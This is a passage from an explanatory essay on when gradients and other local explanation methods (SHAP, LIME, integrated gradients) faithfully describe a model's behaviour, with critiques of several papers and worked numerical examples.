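If a model is not monotonic in a feature, no single sign can describe the feature's effect everywhere. One of their examples is σ(x²), which could represent a health risk that rises when a measurement is too low or too high. At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73. The derivative at −0.5 is negative, so its sign matches the direction of change only for small increases in x.

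The second definition, *quantitative faithfulness*, concerns size. If s is the list of scores and h a change in the features, then

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·s + e(h),

and the error e(h) must shrink faster than h as h goes to zero. The gradient is the only method that satisfies this. But the definition is practically that of a derivative, so the result can't show that a derivative is what the user needs. It also sets no limit on the error for a change of any particular size.

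The experiments by Potyka and colleagues have a similar problem. The researchers trained logistic regression, which applies the logistic function to a linear score, on data about banknotes, diabetes and breast tumours. They compared the feature rankings from the gradient, LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, with the ranking by weight. The average rank correlation was 1 for the gradient, at least 0.976 for LIME, and between −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. They conclude that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all.

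The gradient of a linear classifier is proportional to its weights, so it had to get a perfect result when compared with them. Shapley values measure contributions, which also depend on the feature's value. For one person in the diabetes data, body mass index had the second-largest weight but a Shapley value of only −0.006, as would be expected if that person's body mass index was just below average. The low correlations between Shapley values and weights are therefore weak evidence that SHAP is wrong.

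### Is discrete data to blame?

Potyka and colleagues attribute the noisy gradients that others found on text and images to discrete data. They argue that a neural network's output can change abruptly when someone masks a word or a pixel, and that a faithful explanation should then change abruptly too. This is a reasonable account of the noise, but it doesn't explain saturation.

The rectifier example of Sundararajan and colleagues has a continuous input but still saturates. Smooth functions can saturate too. If we replace the number of failed logins with a continuous quantity, σ(5(x − 7.5)) is smooth and monotonic, so its gradient meets both definitions of faithfulness, but the gradient is almost zero at x = 2.

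The dimmed photographs also count against the claim. Pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, but for most of the photographs the output was nearly flat from about a fifth of full brightness upwards. That range covers about 200 steps for a bright pixel, so the gaps between neighbouring pixel values can't be the cause.

Potyka and colleagues answer the objection about zero derivatives by pointing out that a smooth model also has small derivatives near a point where the derivative is zero, but this justifies relying on the gradient only for small changes.

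Discreteness matters because it sets a minimum size for Δ. A present-or-absent feature always changes by 1, whereas a temperature can change by a hundredth of a degree. Whether a change is small enough for the derivative to be accurate also depends on the curve. The derivative can be accurate for a binary feature if the curve is gentle, as in the simulation by Koenen and Wright, where the slope was close to the true effect of 1. It can also be useless for a continuous feature if the curve is steep.

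### What can someone learn from one gradient?

A user who receives only a gradient usually doesn't know M. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* analyses what such a user can conclude about the classifier. The definition of an informative explanation has these steps:

1. Start with a class of functions that the classifier could be, for example all linear functions.
2. Keep only the functions that give the observed output at the input x₀.
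3. Of these, keep only the functions for which the explanation at x₀ is also correct.

The explanation is informative if the set of functions left after step 3 is less flexible than the set left after step 2. The paper measures flexibility with Rademacher complexity. One draws n inputs at random, labels each 1 or −1 by a coin flip, and finds the function in the set that best matches these labels. The complexity is how well that function matches them, on average, over many draws.

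| Functions considered possible | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | yes |
| Differentiable and within a small distance ε of such a linear function | no |
| All differentiable functions with outputs from −1 to 1 | no |
| All polynomials with outputs from −1 to 1 | no |
| Polynomials of limited degree with bounded coefficients | yes |
| Functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate | yes |

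The output and gradient at one input determine a linear function completely. The small SVM has a score of 2.5 at (4, 3) and a gradient of (0.5, 0.5), so its bias is b = 2.5 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.

The second row shows that a small change to a function can destroy this information. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314.

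For the class of all differentiable functions, the proof takes any function that gives the right output at x₀, replaces it with the true classifier in a tiny region around x₀, and joins the two smoothly. The new function has the correct gradient at x₀, but if the region is small enough, it agrees with the old one at all n random inputs. Learning the gradient therefore doesn't restrict the labels that the remaining functions can fit.

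Limiting only the size of the gradient isn't enough to make it informative. The rate at which the gradient changes must also be limited, and M sets this limit in the error bound. Alternatively, the developer could supply each gradient with a guarantee of how fast it can change within a given distance of the input. The paper proves that this guarantee makes the gradient informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients.

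Other kinds of explanation share this weakness. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though they depend on outputs far from the input. The nearest input with a different label is informative even for very large classes of functions, because all closer inputs must have the original label. But practical programs usually return a nearby input with a different label, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

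The paper concludes that current explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for audits and regulation unless the developer can vouch that the function is simple or the explanation is stable. That is sensible where someone has to rely on a guarantee. But a trained network may be much smoother than the worst function in its class, so the negative results don't show that gradients of real networks are usually misleading. The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces the flexibility by any amount, however small. The paper leaves open how small M must be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

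### Why isn't knowing the function enough?

The email with "prize" and "free" has a score of 2.5 and a gradient of (3, 1, −2, 0.5). A user can work out from these numbers that the offset is −1.5 and then compute the score of any other email, so the gradient is as informative as possible by the definition above.

Knowing the full function still isn't enough to explain what produced the score of 2.5. The user also needs the words in the email and a baseline to compare it with. Determining whether a feature is a suppressor variable also requires data about the classes.

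A user learns nothing from the gradient for a second email, because they already know it from the first. The paper makes the same point about linear functions, whose gradient is fixed, and calls the explanation "trivial". Yet the second email may have a different label for different reasons.

The paper anticipates the objection that an explanation should be about one decision, not the whole function. It replies that nobody can formally judge an explanation method from isolated cases, and that these methods depend on the function's behavior at other inputs anyway. This justifies using the definition to test methods. However, the paper presents informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and the linear SVM shows why it is not sufficient.

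### Different methods cover different changes

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as linear approximations of the same function. The methods differ mainly in the neighbourhood, the set of changes over which the approximation should fit:

| Method | Changes in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small changes |
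| SmoothGrad (averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) | random changes of a chosen typical size |
| Integrated gradients | all features shrink together by a factor between 0 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | all features shrink by a factor close to 1 |
| Removal | one feature becomes 0 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) | random sets of features become 0 |

No linear approximation can fit a nonlinear function everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that any explanation that fits one neighbourhood well fits some other neighbourhood badly. At x = 2, for example, a slope of 0 perfectly predicts the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for changes of up to 1 in either direction. A slope of 0.5 correctly predicts the effect of setting x to 0, but is wrong for all smaller changes.

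Another test used a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. It altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should leave the prediction almost unchanged if the method is good. Which methods did best depended largely on how the features were altered. Removal, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added.

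For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend gradients, SmoothGrad or a version of LIME that uses small random changes. Removing features by setting them to zero can miss effects in such data. For example, the score sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so changing x from 1 to 0 leaves the score unchanged, although raising x from 1 to 1.1 would lower it by 0.31. For binary data, they recommend removal, LIME or KernelSHAP, and consider gradients invalid. For discrete features with more than two values, they consider none of the eight methods suitable and advise designing a new one.

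This is a good default, but the rule for binary data is too strict for functions that are linear between 0 and 1, and the recommendation for continuous data depends on what the user wants to know. Han and colleagues require a method to recover the weights when the model is linear. Integrated gradients fail this test because they give each weight times its feature's value, but someone asking how much each feature contributed would want that product.

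### A practical check

Users can choose the neighbourhood themselves. They can list the changes that could really occur, measure the effects of some of them, and compare these with the derivative's predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, provide a suitable measure, called infidelity. For an explanation φ and random changes d, it is the average of

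(d·φ − [f(x + d) − f(x)])².

The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes to the features are considered. It is the gradient if the changes are vanishingly small steps in single features, but if single features are removed, the best explanation gives the measured effects of those removals.

Suppose a mechanic can repair the faulty pump, which has a score of 6, in four ways:

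| Repair | Predicted change | Measured change | Predicted label | Actual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the rotor (vibration 3 to 2.8) | −1.2 | −1.16 | faulty | faulty |
| Replace a bearing (vibration 3 to 1.9) | −6.6 | −5.39 | sound | faulty |
| Tighten the mountings (vibration 3 to 1) | −12 | −8 | sound | sound |
| Fit a fan (temperature 1 to 0.5) | −3.5 | −3.5 | faulty | faulty |

The infidelity is 4.4 if all four repairs are equally common, but only 0.5 if the mountings are excluded. An average can also hide the error that matters most. The prediction for the bearing is much more accurate than the one for the mountings, but it is the only one that gives the wrong label.

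The list should include large changes and combinations. Otherwise, the check would miss the jump in the failed-login example and the joint effect of "excellent" and "superb".

Measurements should start from the raw input, because preprocessing can make a linear score nonlinear in that input, as scaling did with the newsgroup posts. Even a linear SVM can then fail the check.

When only a few changes are possible, measuring the effect of each one is simpler than using the derivative. For a long list of changes, testing the derivative's predictions on a random sample can be enough. If the errors are small for all 60 changes in a random sample, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the changes on the list have large errors. This applies only to that list, and rare but important changes need to be measured separately.

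If the sample reveals large errors, the user can measure or correct the doubtful estimates and keep the rest. Zhang and Wang did this for GPT-2 on completing a sentence with the right name. They corrected only the estimates whose warning ratio was at least 0.1, which gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every estimate and took 28% of the computation.
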